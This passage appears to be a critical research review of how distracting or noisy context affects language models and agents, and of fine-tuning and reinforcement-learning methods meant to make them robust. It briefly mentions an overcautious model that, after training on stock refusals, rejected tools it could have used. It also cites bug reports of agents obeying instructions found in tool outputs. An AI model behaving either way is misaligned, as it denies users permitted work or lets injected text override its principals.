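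They also argue that good reasoning doesn't protect agents from noise. They describe models that mistook noise for an important clue and built an elaborate argument around it, and they blame training data from which developers had removed the noise. This is a common explanation, but they didn't test it, since none of their experiments varied the training data. Their main results also partly contradict the claim about reasoning. On τ²-bench with tool noise, models with reasoning kept about 69% of their clean score on average, compared with 62% for those without. Reasoning models also kept more on VitaBench, and kept less only on the search questions. The explanation supports the later work of Chen and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers and train agents in noisy environments.

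### Tools that help only when the context is clean

Giving a model tools can make distractors more harmful. Lee and colleagues turned some of the reasoning models from NoisyBench into agents by giving them tools such as a search function and a calculator. The agents did better than the same models without tools on clean problems, but worse on problems with any of the three kinds of distractors.

This reversal is more informative than a simple fall in scores, because if the agent software had just been badly designed, the agents should have done worse on the clean problems too.

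Lee and colleagues offer three explanations. Agents may trust tool outputs and other text in the context too much. When they plan over several steps, they may carry a false idea from one step to the next. Distractors may also lead them to make unnecessary searches, which bring in more irrelevant text.

All three explanations are plausible, but Lee and colleagues didn't test any of them separately. Their abstract still presents too much trust in tool outputs as a finding. They could have tested that by keeping the distractors in the problem and replacing the tools' outputs with clean ones. They could have checked the third explanation simply by counting searches with and without distractors. The best support for the second is from outside NoisyBench: Serval's wrong counts, which were never corrected.

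### Pop-ups and adverts

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and choosing where to click, so they see the same adverts and pop-ups a person would. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Caution for the Environment*, tested whether harmless content like this would distract agents from their task. They made 1,198 screenshots, each with a goal and something on the screen that suggested a different action. In the largest group, a pop-up appeared while the agent was supposed to be browsing a shopping site. The agent could dismiss the pop-up by closing it or pressing a button such as "No thanks". If the agent accepted the offer instead, the researchers counted it as distracted.

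All ten models were sometimes distracted, with average rates ranging from 6.8% to 28.4%. GPT-4o was distracted 9.1% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14.3%. SeeClick, a small model trained to operate screens, had the lowest rate, but partly because nearly half of its clicks matched none of the available actions, distracting or not.

To test whether the agents were distracted because they misread the screen, Ma and colleagues gave them a written list of the available actions, which removed most of the difficulty of reading it. In the pop-up tests, GPT-4o's rate of distraction then rose from 6.5% to 26.0%, and its rate of correct actions fell from 86.6% to 73.0%, so misreading evidently wasn't the problem. The distraction rate rose even further in weaker models, to 77.5% for Qwen-VL-Plus, but part of that increase came from clicks that had previously landed on nothing.

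The screenshots don't all test the same thing. In the 110 chat examples, messages on the screen gave explicit directions for another action, so they were closer to stray instructions than to adverts. In the 250 search examples, the distractor was a fake search result that GPT-4 had written, so choosing it is partly a failure to spot a fake. The pop-ups are the clearest case of irrelevant content. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the agents people use now.

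### Robots and side remarks

People who give a robot an order may also mention the weather or where they left something else. *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues, 2026) added such remarks to written commands for simulated robots. The models that control these robots turn a camera image and a command into movements.

LLARP, a model that moves around a simulated home and fetches things, succeeded 98.3% of the time with the original commands. Adding a short unrelated remark, such as one about cooking dinner, lowered this to 90.8%. Adding a remark of about the same length about another object's location lowered it to 46.2%. In one run, the command to find a lid and take it to the black table came with a remark that there was an apple on the sofa. The robot went to the sofa, then wandered from room to room picking up a box, some Lego, a strawberry, a toy aeroplane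 and finally a spoon.

Longer remarks also did more harm, even when they had nothing to do with the robot's surroundings. With seven to ten unrelated words, LLARP's success rate fell to 60.7%. Another model, OpenVLA, fell from 77.5% to 18.9% on a set of tasks with a robot arm. Some models were affected much less. π0, a newer model, fell only from 97.5% to 84.9% on a different set of arm tasks.

Irrelevance is probably only part of the cause. When people rephrased the commands without changing their meaning, LLARP's success rate fell to 83.7% and OpenVLA's, on the same tasks as before, to 58.2%. These models seem to struggle with almost any wording unlike the short commands in their training. The arm tests also used no punctuation, so a remark that the bowl was in the basket ran into an order to move a wine bottle. The results are consistent with clean training making models fragile, but they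 don't isolate that effect, because the tests didn't compare models trained with and without side remarks.

Comparing remarks of similar length gives stronger evidence. Mentioning an object and its location hurt LLARP's performance far more than mentioning dinner did. The difference was much smaller in some of the arm tests. On tasks about picking up different objects, OpenVLA succeeded 74.2% of the time with a short unrelated remark and 72.5% of the time with one about location.

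### Instruction files in code repositories

Software developers often add a file of notes for coding agents to a project, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file, and companies that make coding agents recommend them. The file might describe the project's folders, explain how to run the tests and set style rules. The agent software puts it into the context for every task, so much of it may be irrelevant to any particular bug.

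*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether the files help. The study ran four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less well-known ones. Each agent attempted the tasks without a file and with a model-written one. It also attempted the 138 tasks with the file written by the project's developers.

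The files made little difference to success rates. Those written by models lowered the rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while those written by developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. If the developers' files had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 21% of the time. But each agent attempted each task only once per setting, so a small benefit is still possible.

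The files did make the agents do more work. With a file written by a model, the average cost of a task rose by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others. This wasn't because the agents misunderstood the files, since they used uv, a program for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files. But the descriptions of the project didn't help them find the relevant code sooner.

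An AGENTS.md file isn't a pure distractor, and some of the extra work may be what the developers wanted. For example, a project may require extra tests even if they don't change whether a bug gets fixed. But GPT-5.1 mini also wasted steps searching for the file and reading it, sometimes repeatedly, when the text was already in its context.

The study also shows a weakness in using the robustness gap to evaluate agents. If extra text makes an agent do a fifth more work but the agent still reaches the right result, the gap is zero, even though the user pays more and waits longer.

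Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out files written by models and limiting the others to requirements that agents wouldn't find elsewhere in the project. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that developers shouldn't assume a permanent file helps, but it warns against rejecting such files altogether. A short command specific to the project might prevent a long failed search and save more work than it adds.

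### Failures outside the laboratory

Public bug reports show that similar problems occur in working software. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, cites some of these reports as evidence of failures that future tests should cover. It cites two, from the projects agent-framework and openclaw, for models treating instructions in a tool's output as part of their system prompt, and two more, from hermes-agent and claude-code, for conversations so long that they crowded out information the agent needed to use its tools.

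These bug reports are weaker evidence than the experiments because they don't usually compare the same run with and without the unwanted text. They also can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

Another report in the collection describes the opposite problem in a project called xagent, where the software dropped certain error messages from the history. The model couldn't see that its last attempt had failed, so it repeated the same call indefinitely. Software that removes clutter from the context can also remove an error message the agent needs.

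## Does fine-tuning on noisy examples teach models to ignore irrelevant context?

Engineers added noise to training data long before large language models existed. They shifted a neural network's inputs by small random amounts and kept the correct answers the same, and the network often did better on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed mathematically what this does. For a network with one output y, training with small noise of variance η² has roughly the same effect as minimising:

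error on clean inputs + (η² ÷ 2) × average of Σ (∂y/∂x)²

Here the error is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, ∂y/∂x is how quickly the output changes with one input, and the sum covers all the inputs. If the output changes ten times as quickly, the penalty is a hundred times as large, so training with noise makes the network's response smoother. Earlier analyses found a penalty that also involved second derivatives. That penalty had no lower limit, which made it hard to minimise directly, and Bishop showed that first derivatives are enough.

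Adding an irrelevant passage is different because the change isn't small and smoothness doesn't help. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) uses a passage about officials meeting in Hungary to dissolve the Warsaw Pact. A model that relies on the passage should change its answer if someone replaces "Hungary" with "Russia", but not if someone adds several paragraphs about another subject. The model has to learn to select the relevant text, and the size of a change doesn't show its relevance. Bishop's result therefore doesn't show whether training with distractors works.

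### The right answer to a question with a useless passage

Li and colleagues wanted models to follow relevant context even when it contradicted their memory, and to disregard irrelevant context. They fine-tuned Google's T5 and PaLM models, the largest with 540 billion parameters, on questions with four kinds of context:

| Context | Answer the model learned to give |
|---|---|
| Relevant passage | The correct answer, from the passage |
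| Altered passage | The false answer, from the passage |
| Irrelevant passage | Its own answer from before the training |
| No passage | Its own answer from before the training |

Unusually, when the passage is irrelevant, the model is trained on the answer it gave without the passage, right or wrong, because ignoring a passage means answering as if it weren't there. The model also learned to add a note such as "(irrelevant context)".

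To test this, the researchers paired questions with passages that were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. One question asked how British art had survived in Normandy, and its passage was about Norman art in Britain. Before fine-tuning, T5 copied "stonework and metalwork" from the passage. Afterwards, it answered "In museums" and marked the context as irrelevant. That answer is a guess, but the test only checked whether the model took its answer from the passage.

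Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on relevant passages alone made them copy from irrelevant ones much more often. This supports the claim that clean training makes models distractible. Their experiment also includes a score from before training, which the GSM-DC experiment lacked.

Adding irrelevant passages to the training data wasn't enough to fix this. In one version, Li and colleagues included irrelevant passages but always used the correct answer as the target, as most question-answering datasets do. That model did only slightly better than the one trained on relevant passages alone, and much worse than the original model. When the largest PaLM was trained on its own earlier answers instead, it avoided copying six times as often as when trained on correct answers, and 1.6 times as often as before fine-tuning. However, the training data included irrelevant passages from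 the same dataset as the test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of irrelevant text.

The targets matter because a model trained to give the correct answer even when the passage doesn't contain it may learn that passages are unreliable. When a passage contradicted a fact that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM knew, the version trained on correct answers followed the passage only 15% of the time. A version trained with the better targets, but without altered passages, followed it 33% of the time. Also removing a dataset whose passages were chosen by a search system, many of which didn't support the answer, raised this to 52%. Badly labelled noise can therefore teach a model to ignore useful context and still leave it prone to copying from irrelevant passages.

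### A thousand questions

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) used far less data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B separately on three sets of questions, using 1,000 questions from one set and 500 or fewer from each of the others. Questions in two of the sets take several steps to answer, such as finding out who somebody's father was and then where he died. At each step, the model received one of three passages with equal probability: the top Google result, a result from about ninth place, or the top result for a different question. Training took at most three and a half hours on a single processor.

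The researchers compared this model with a copy trained only on top results. Averaged over the three sets, training on the mixture improved the score by 0.2 points when the test passage was the top result, 0.4 points when it was a low-ranked result and 3.2 points when it was random. The 0.2-point gain could easily be due to chance, since repeated training runs often differed by more than that on the same test.

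The 3.2-point gain removed nearly all the harm from random passages. With random passages, the copy trained on top results averaged 45.3 and the copy trained on the mixture averaged 48.4, close to the 48.7 averaged by a copy trained and tested without any passages. Training on the mixture also didn't lower the average score when the passages were good.

Any fine-tuning on the task produced most of the improvement over the original model. When Yoran and colleagues gave the original Llama a few worked examples in the prompt, random passages lowered its average score from 42.4 to 30.7. On questions that need several steps, the model failed to reach an answer more than a third of the time, usually because it got stuck in a loop, so part of the loss had little to do with believing the passages. Even training on top results alone may have taught it to finish.

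Even the training data made up only of top results includes some noise, because Google's first result doesn't always contain the answer. Yoran and colleagues note that they didn't guarantee it would. Their experiment therefore compares less noisy training data with noisier data. A model trained only on passages that contained the answer might have been more distractible, in which case the mixture would have shown a larger gain over it.

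The benefit carried over to only one of two question sets not used in training. When given random passages, the model trained on the mixture scored 43.6 on Bamboogle, whose questions take several steps to answer, while the model trained on top results scored 38.4. On questions that ask for rough estimates, such as how many high fives LeBron James has given, they scored 27.6 and 27.9, respectively. Both sets have fewer than 300 questions, so neither result is very precise.

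### Choosing harder distractors

If random passages are easy to ignore, a model might learn more from misleading ones. Amiraz and colleagues collected candidate passages for each question in several ways. They took highly ranked search results that didn't contain the answer. They also altered the search by subtracting the answer's numerical representation from the question's, to find passages related to the question but not to the answer. Finally, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages that either discussed a related topic, described a hypothetical case, denied a wrong answer or tentatively suggested one. For a question about fifth-anniversary gifts, the passage describing a hypothetical case said that ancient Roman couples went on a week-long hunting trip.

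They then scored every candidate passage by its distracting effect, the probability that a model would try to answer from it. Re-ranked search results were the best single source of distracting passages, but another method produced the most distracting passage for about 48% of questions.

For the training set, they gave each of 800 questions five passages. Half the questions had one relevant passage and four of the most distracting ones, and the rest had five distracting passages and no relevant one. They compared this with training on the top five search results. The table gives mean accuracy over four test sets, depending on whether any passage contained the answer:

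| Fine-tuning | Llama 3B, answer present | Llama 3B, answer absent | Llama 8B, answer present | Llama 8B, answer absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 20.8 | 64.6 | 20.1 |
| Search results | 63.6 | 19.9 | 70.7 | 30.7 |
| Hard distractors | 65.1 | 31.4 | 69.4 | 39.8 |

Nearly all the benefit came when no passage contained the answer and the model had to rely on its memory. When the answer was present, hard distractors helped the smaller model slightly and made the larger one slightly worse.

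The passages' difficulty may be only part of the reason for this. Half the questions in the hard training set had no relevant passage. Judging from the test scores, only about three in ten lacked one in the ordinary search results. The hard set therefore also gave the models more practice at answering from memory. To separate the two effects, Amiraz and colleagues would have needed a training set in which half the questions came with five easy distractors.

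The paper's headline gain of "up to 7.5%" is in percentage points and comes from the test set where the 3-billion-parameter model gained most. Averaged across the four test sets, training with hard distractors beat the best alternative on each set by 4.9 points for that model but only 1.7 for the 8-billion-parameter model, where it did slightly worse than the best alternative on one set.

### Do stronger models need this much care?

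Two models are too few to establish a trend, but *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) found a similar pattern. The advantage of sophisticated training methods over simple ones shrank as models became more capable. For the strongest models in the study, training with randomly selected documents worked at least as well as the sophisticated methods, and the benefits carried over to other datasets.

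The study offers several explanations. Newer models were better at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, which could help them detect when a document had misled them. After simple training, their attention also seemed to concentrate on the useful documents, although attention is weak evidence of what information a model uses.

This is a reason to doubt that strong models benefit from carefully selected distractors, but not to doubt noise training itself, because random documents are noise too. Noise training still helped the 80-billion-parameter AliceAI model, removing most of the performance loss caused by irrelevant documents. A developer with a strong model might reasonably start with random documents and move to harder distractors only if tests show a remaining weakness.

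### When fine-tuning makes things worse

Lee and colleagues had much worse results with a much broader training set. Their set, NoisyInstruct, starts from an NVIDIA collection of maths, coding, science, conversation and safety examples. Some examples contain only the question, and others add a distractor, a hint or both. The hints are encyclopedia-style passages that give useful background but not the answer. The distractors are random documents, random chats and hard negatives, as in NoisyBench, but the random ones come from different sources. In fine-tuning, a model learned to write out both the answer and the useful reference text.

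The table shows how three models scored on NoisyBench before and after this training. The main figures are NoisyBench's own harmonic averages, and those in brackets are ordinary means of the same eleven scores.

| Model | Distractor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 (46.6) | 21.2 (31.9) |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chat | 34.8 (43.0) | 21.7 (25.9) |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | 24.6 (34.4) | 16.7 (25.2) |
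| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 11.6 (36.2) | 8.9 (41.3) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random chat | 23.0 (37.2) | 17.4 (26.0) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negatives | 6.3 (26.8) | 14.7 (34.7) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random documents | 45.5 (52.6) | 32.1 (37.9) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random chat | 49.4 (53.7) | 34.6 (39.1) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negatives | 41.6 (50.3) | 27.5 (33.7) |

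Fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse with every kind of distractor. The DeepSeek model's results were mixed. With random documents, its harmonic average fell, mainly because its score in the mock shop dropped from 1.7 to 1.1, but its ordinary mean rose by 5 points. Lee and colleagues say fine-tuning helped this model only with hard negatives, but by the ordinary mean it also helped with random documents.

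They attribute the failure to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning from new examples. If so, the models already had some resistance to noise, and the training weakened it. The losses were broad. With random documents in the context, Qwen3-30B-A3B's score fell from 60.1 to 38.4 on competition maths and from 42.3 to 28.5 on difficult science questions.

But these results don't show that the models became more distractible. If fine-tuning also made them worse at clean maths problems, the robustness gap might be unchanged or even smaller. Lee and colleagues don't report the fine-tuned models' scores on clean problems, and they didn't train a copy on the same questions and answers without distractors. That copy might have done just as badly, which would mean the noise didn't cause the poor results.

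The starting scores are also puzzling. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 18.7 on competition maths with random documents, but the main NoisyBench results give 60.0 for the same test. According to the paper's appendix, both experiments used the same version of the model, so something else about the set-up must have differed. The comparison before and after training may still be fair.

Forgetting on this scale is plausible. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) fine-tuned the last four layers of trained models on text with corrupted characters. The models' outputs seemed to become more stable under noise, but their accuracy on ordinary tasks fell to almost zero. When the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, to a tenth, the models kept their accuracy on clean text. The benefit was modest, 5 to 8 points on a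 test of judging whether film reviews are positive. Lee and colleagues used the original, higher learning rate, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute their result to it with any confidence.

The source of the training answers could also have caused the damage. NVIDIA's collection includes many answers written by other models, so the fine-tuned models had to imitate those models as well as ignore distractors. Li and colleagues used the model's own answers for irrelevant passages. In the tool-use experiments, Kovalenko and Redchych did the same for their near misses, and their model kept its ability to decline unsuitable tools. These results suggest that the source may matter, but nobody has tested this by changing only who wrote the answers.

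The kind of model may matter too. All three models that Lee and colleagues trained reason at length before answering, an ability their developers put a lot of work into. Fine-tuning that shortens or reshapes this reasoning could ruin a model's performance on maths problems, with or without distractors. The Llama models in the successful retrieval experiments mostly gave short answers to factual questions, so fine-tuning had less reasoning to disrupt.

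Those experiments were also a much easier test. Yoran and colleagues mostly tested each model on the kind of question it had practised, so learning the format would improve its score. NoisyBench includes airline bookings, competition maths and social bias, and a model has to learn to ignore distractors without losing any of these abilities. Yoran and colleagues also changed their model less, training a small number of added weights on at most about 1,600 examples, whereas the versions of NoisyInstruct range from 4,500 to 4.5 million examples.

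Finally, Lee and colleagues cut off training examples at 8,192 tokens, so most of NoisyBench's distractors were longer than any the models had trained on. If the long training examples put the question last, as the benchmark does, cutting them could also have removed the question.

### The price on clean inputs

Fine-tuning on noisy examples can lower accuracy on clean inputs even when it makes a model better at ignoring irrelevant context, as happened in GSM-DC when models were trained with light distractors. Models can also learn other, unwanted patterns from the training data. In one case, a model trained on stock refusals learned to reject tools that it could have used.

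Tao and colleagues measured this drawback with the control that the NoisyInstruct experiment lacked. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on ordinary text and on text with corrupted characters, keeping everything else the same. They then replaced a growing share of the characters in the test questions with random ones. The tasks were to identify the topic of a news story and to judge whether a film review was positive. Each cell gives accuracy after clean training, then after noise training.

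| Model and task | No noise | 10% of characters | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news | 67 → 68 | 67 → 69 | 62 → 67 | 46 → 59 |
| 1.5B, reviews | 90 → 87 | 79 → 77 | 71 → 68 | 57 → 62 |
| 7B, news | 76 → 72 | 76 → 73 | 76 → 71 | 61 → 66 |
| 7B, reviews | 91 → 91 | 83 → 88 | 71 → 77 | 55 → 74 |

Noise training helped in all four cases when nearly a third of the characters were wrong, but hurt in two of them when 20% or fewer were wrong. On clean text, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 4 points on news stories and the smaller model lost 3 on reviews, although the paper says that noise training preserves clean performance. Whether noise training is worthwhile depends on how corrupted the text will be in use, and few users mistype as many as 30% of their letters.

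### Does practice with one kind of noise help with another?

A typo damages text that the model needs, so the model has to recover the meaning rather than ignore something irrelevant. Unlike Bishop's small random shifts, a typo can change the model's input substantially, because one wrong character can break a familiar word into several unrelated tokens. Tao and colleagues found that a single wrong character altered about three tokens on average, while deleting a whole word altered between one and two.

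Their language models did become less sensitive to one kind of noise after training on another. The researchers continued training some models on text with wrong characters and others on text with missing words. They measured how far character noise shifted the models' next-token predictions, on a scale where zero means no change. Both kinds of training reduced the average shift from 0.30 to 0.17. However, the baseline models had no extra training, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional text rather than the noise. The averages also cover nine models trained on character noise but only six trained on missing words.

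Embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that search systems can compare passages, adapted less well to kinds of noise they hadn't been trained on. After training with character noise, one such model kept 59% of its clean performance when a tenth of the characters were wrong, up from 52%, but it was no better at handling missing words. Training on a mixture of wrong characters, missing words and keyboard slips protected it at least as well against character noise and kept it robust to missing words. For these models, at least, developers need to include each kind of noise they expect in use.

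## Does reinforcement learning with noise work better?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of someone else's answers, so the model may learn to ignore distractors without adopting a different style of reasoning. The idea of training with noise is older than language models, because agents that learn to control simulated bodies have a similar problem.

### Busy backgrounds

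The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated tasks, such as catching a ball in a cup, that an agent can learn from camera images. The camera angle and the background stay the same, so every change in the picture matters to the task. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds videos to the background, changes the objects' colours and moves the camera. The best agents trained on the plain version lost half their score when the new background made up less than a tenth of the blended image.

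Training with video backgrounds improved scores on unseen videos, but the gains levelled off as the number of training videos grew. Combined distractions did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. One agent kept 80% of its score when the camera moved slightly, 97% when colours changed and 87% with video backgrounds. Multiplying these gives 68%, but the agent kept only 42% with all three together.

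Robotics researchers often use domain randomisation, which means varying the textures, friction and other features of the simulator during training. The real world is then more likely to fall within the range of conditions the agent has practised on.

Performance also depends on what the agent learns to predict. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an agent's internal state to predict rewards and its own next state, and to hold little other information. The agent averaged 701 points on the distracting tasks. When they trained nearly the same system to reconstruct the image, including the background, it averaged 417. DreamerV3, a well-known system that also reconstructs images, averaged 277.

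### Comparing attempts at the same task

Most of the experiments on language models use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt earns a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training software then calculates each attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

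If the model succeeds in three of four attempts, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 0.58, and the failure has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempt less likely, but limits how much one update can change the model. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

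Every step in an attempt shares the same advantage. If the model spends half its reasoning on an irrelevant document but still gets the right answer, training reinforces that half too. A more detailed reward can reduce this problem. When Su and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on texts with stray instructions, they rewarded it separately for each instruction it ignored.

### Rewarding the right passage

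Lee and colleagues used GRPO to train models on NoisyInstruct, the dataset that had mostly made their models worse when used for fine-tuning. They first rewarded only the final answer, with another model, gpt-oss-20b, as the judge. They argue that this outcome reward is the same whether a correct answer came from the useful passage or from memory, and whether a wrong answer came from ignorance or distraction.

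Reinforcement learning with noise can still help. Suppose attempts that ignore a distractor are right 80% of the time and attempts that follow it are right 40% of the time. Ignoring the distractor then earns more reward on average, so GRPO will tend to favour doing so over many tasks. But 40% of the distracted attempts still receive the full reward, which makes learning slower and less reliable.

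Lee and colleagues therefore added a rationale-aware reward (RARE). While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the useful information into a marked section. The judge compares this section with a reference passage and rewards the model if the two match.

The table shows NoisyBench scores before and after training. The main figures are harmonic averages and those in brackets are ordinary means.

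| Model | Distractor | Before | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 (46.6) | 38.1 (47.7) | 44.6 (51.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chat | 34.8 (43.0) | 39.2 (45.0) | 40.8 (47.5) |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | 24.6 (34.4) | 31.5 (40.8) | 33.4 (42.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 11.6 (36.2) | 19.5 (42.6) | 23.9 (45.2) |
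| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random chat | 23.0 (37.2) | 21.6 (35.2) | 26.5 (38.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negatives | 6.3 (26.8) | 23.4 (39.7) | 25.6 (42.4) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random documents | 45.5 (52.6) | 46.2 (53.3) | 47.6 (54.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random chat | 49.4 (53.7) | 50.3 (55.2) | 50.5 (55.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negatives | 41.6 (50.3) | 42.3 (50.8) | 44.4 (52.7) |

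One figure in the table differs from the paper. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, Lee and colleagues report an average of 55.5 after training with RARE, a gain of 55%. The harmonic mean of the eleven scores they list is 44.6, a gain of 25%. The reported average can't be right, because a harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, which is 51.0 here. The other averages reported for the trained models are within half a point of the harmonic means of their scores.

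Even the corrected figure depends heavily on one reasoning test, BBEH-Mini, where the model scored 33.4 with RARE and 15.9 with outcome reward alone. If the model had also scored 15.9 with RARE, its RARE average would have been 39.4, barely above its average of 38.1 with outcome reward alone.

The DeepSeek model has the largest percentage gain, a fourfold increase in the harmonic mean with hard negatives. Much of this again comes from using the harmonic mean, because the model's score in the mock shop rose from a very low 0.8 to 7.2. The ordinary mean still rose by 58%. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the harmonic mean rose by only 2% to 7%.

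Reinforcement learning did much better than fine-tuning on the same dataset. Rewarding the useful passage added a further 0.3 to 3.7 points to the ordinary mean. With hard negatives, outcome reward alone produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models. The abstract therefore understates the effect of outcome reward by listing it among the methods that "fail to ensure robustness".

It is less clear whether practice with noise caused the gains. Lee and colleagues didn't train a model on the same questions without the distractors, and their comparison of training methods doesn't include scores on clean problems. Outcome reward raised Qwen3-4B's score on competition maths with random documents from 18.7 to 27.7, but that gain could come from practice at solving problems alone. RARE raised the score to 28.8, still less than half the untrained model's score in the main NoisyBench results.

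The comparison between RARE and outcome reward is more informative because both use the same data. During training with RARE, distractors misdirected a steadily smaller share of the model's reasoning. This suggests that the model was learning to filter them out, at least on the training problems.

A practical drawback of RARE is that someone has to know the correct passage in advance. Lee and colleagues knew it because a language model had written the useful hints for their dataset. An ordinary collection of company documents has no labels marking the correct passage.

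### A reward without a known passage

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, found a way around this. Their model quotes from a document as it reasons, and a separate model, which doesn't change during training, measures how predictable each quotation is:

reward = 1 − (loss with the question and document ÷ loss without them)

The loss is the average of −log p over the quotation's tokens, where p is the probability the separate model assigns to each token. If providing the question and document lowers the loss from 4.0 to 0.4, the quotation receives a reward of 0.9. A platitude gets a lower reward because it is easy to predict even without the question and document.

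With this reward, Qwen3-8B scored 36.2% on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test about long documents. A version trained with the same instructions to quote but with outcome reward alone scored 31.8%. LongR's score changed by only a point or two when the test was repeated with different random choices, so randomness in the answers is unlikely to explain the difference.

But almost any accurate quotation becomes easier to predict once the document is available, so irrelevant quotations earn a positive reward too. In Yu and colleagues' controlled comparisons, relevant quotations always scored higher than irrelevant ones. When the task was to find one fact in a long unrelated text, though, the model trained with LongR quoted about as many irrelevant passages as the model trained on outcome reward alone. LongR seems to help a model use a long document without making it much better at ignoring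 the irrelevant parts.

### Noisy practice for agents

Chen and colleagues' method, NoisyAgent, applies the idea to agents that talk to customers and call tools. A language model adds noise by making the simulated customers vague, inconsistent or prone to irrelevant detail, and by adding faults and unnecessary detail to some tool outputs. The customer's underlying request stays the same, so the task should still be solvable.

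For each task, the agent makes some attempts in a clean environment and others in a noisy one, with noise in at most half of them. Chen and colleagues calculate the advantages separately for the two groups. Suppose that four clean attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and four noisy attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages would be:

| Attempt | Separate groups | All eight together |
|---|---|---|
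| Clean success | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Clean failure | −1.73 | −1.00 |
| Noisy success | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| Noisy failure | −0.58 | −1.00 |

With separate groups, the one success under noise counts three times as much as a clean success, because it was harder to achieve. If all eight attempts were in one group, both kinds of success would count equally, and the noisy attempts would have a combined advantage of −2. Training would then discourage much of what the agent does under noise simply because noisy tasks are harder.

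Training starts without noise. When the robustness gap for a kind of noise falls below 5 percentage points, the software makes that noise more severe and adds it to more attempts. This rule could increase the noise too early, because an agent that fails every task also has a small gap. Before training, Qwen3-8B completed 1.75% of VitaBench's travel tasks without noise and 0.75% with it. Based on those tasks alone, the gap would be 1 percentage point and the rule would increase the noise immediately.

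Chen and colleagues tested the agents on the noisy versions of τ²-bench and VitaBench that Wang and colleagues had built. In the noisy shop setting, Qwen3-8B completed 24.12% of tasks before training, 31.80% after reinforcement learning in clean environments, and 36.40% after training with noise. Both kinds of training used the same algorithm, a variant of GRPO. The table averages the results over all six settings, which also include an airline, a telecoms company, a delivery service, in-store services and travel.

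| Model | Training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3 | 14.9 | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean | 28.6 | 22.1 | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | With noise | 29.9 | 25.9 | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7 | 21.5 | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | Clean | 35.9 | 27.5 | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | With noise | 37.7 | 32.1 | 85% |

This is better evidence for noise training than the RARE results, because it includes a model trained on clean tasks with the same algorithm. Noise training also slightly raised scores on clean tasks in all six settings for both models. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise works like extra difficulty, teaching the agent to recover from mistakes.

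The results give less support to their explanation of why agents are fragile. Clean training raised scores on noisy tasks, and the share of their clean score that agents kept on those tasks stayed almost the same. The gap between clean and noisy scores did grow, from about 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points for the smaller model, but mainly because the clean score rose. If clean training had taught these agents to rely on tidy inputs, the share they kept should have fallen.

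### Too much noise

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using Qwen3-8B and the delivery service:

| Version | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 22.25 | 21.50 |
| Fixed level of noise | 21.50 | 20.00 |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75 | 13.25 |
| No noise | 21.25 | 16.00 |
| No training | 13.75 | 11.75 |

An agent trained with noise in every attempt did worse on noisy tasks than one that had never trained with noise. It learned little overall, scoring only a point above the untrained model on clean tasks. Gradually increasing the noise helped much less than mixing clean and noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues didn't test how much calculating the advantages separately contributes.

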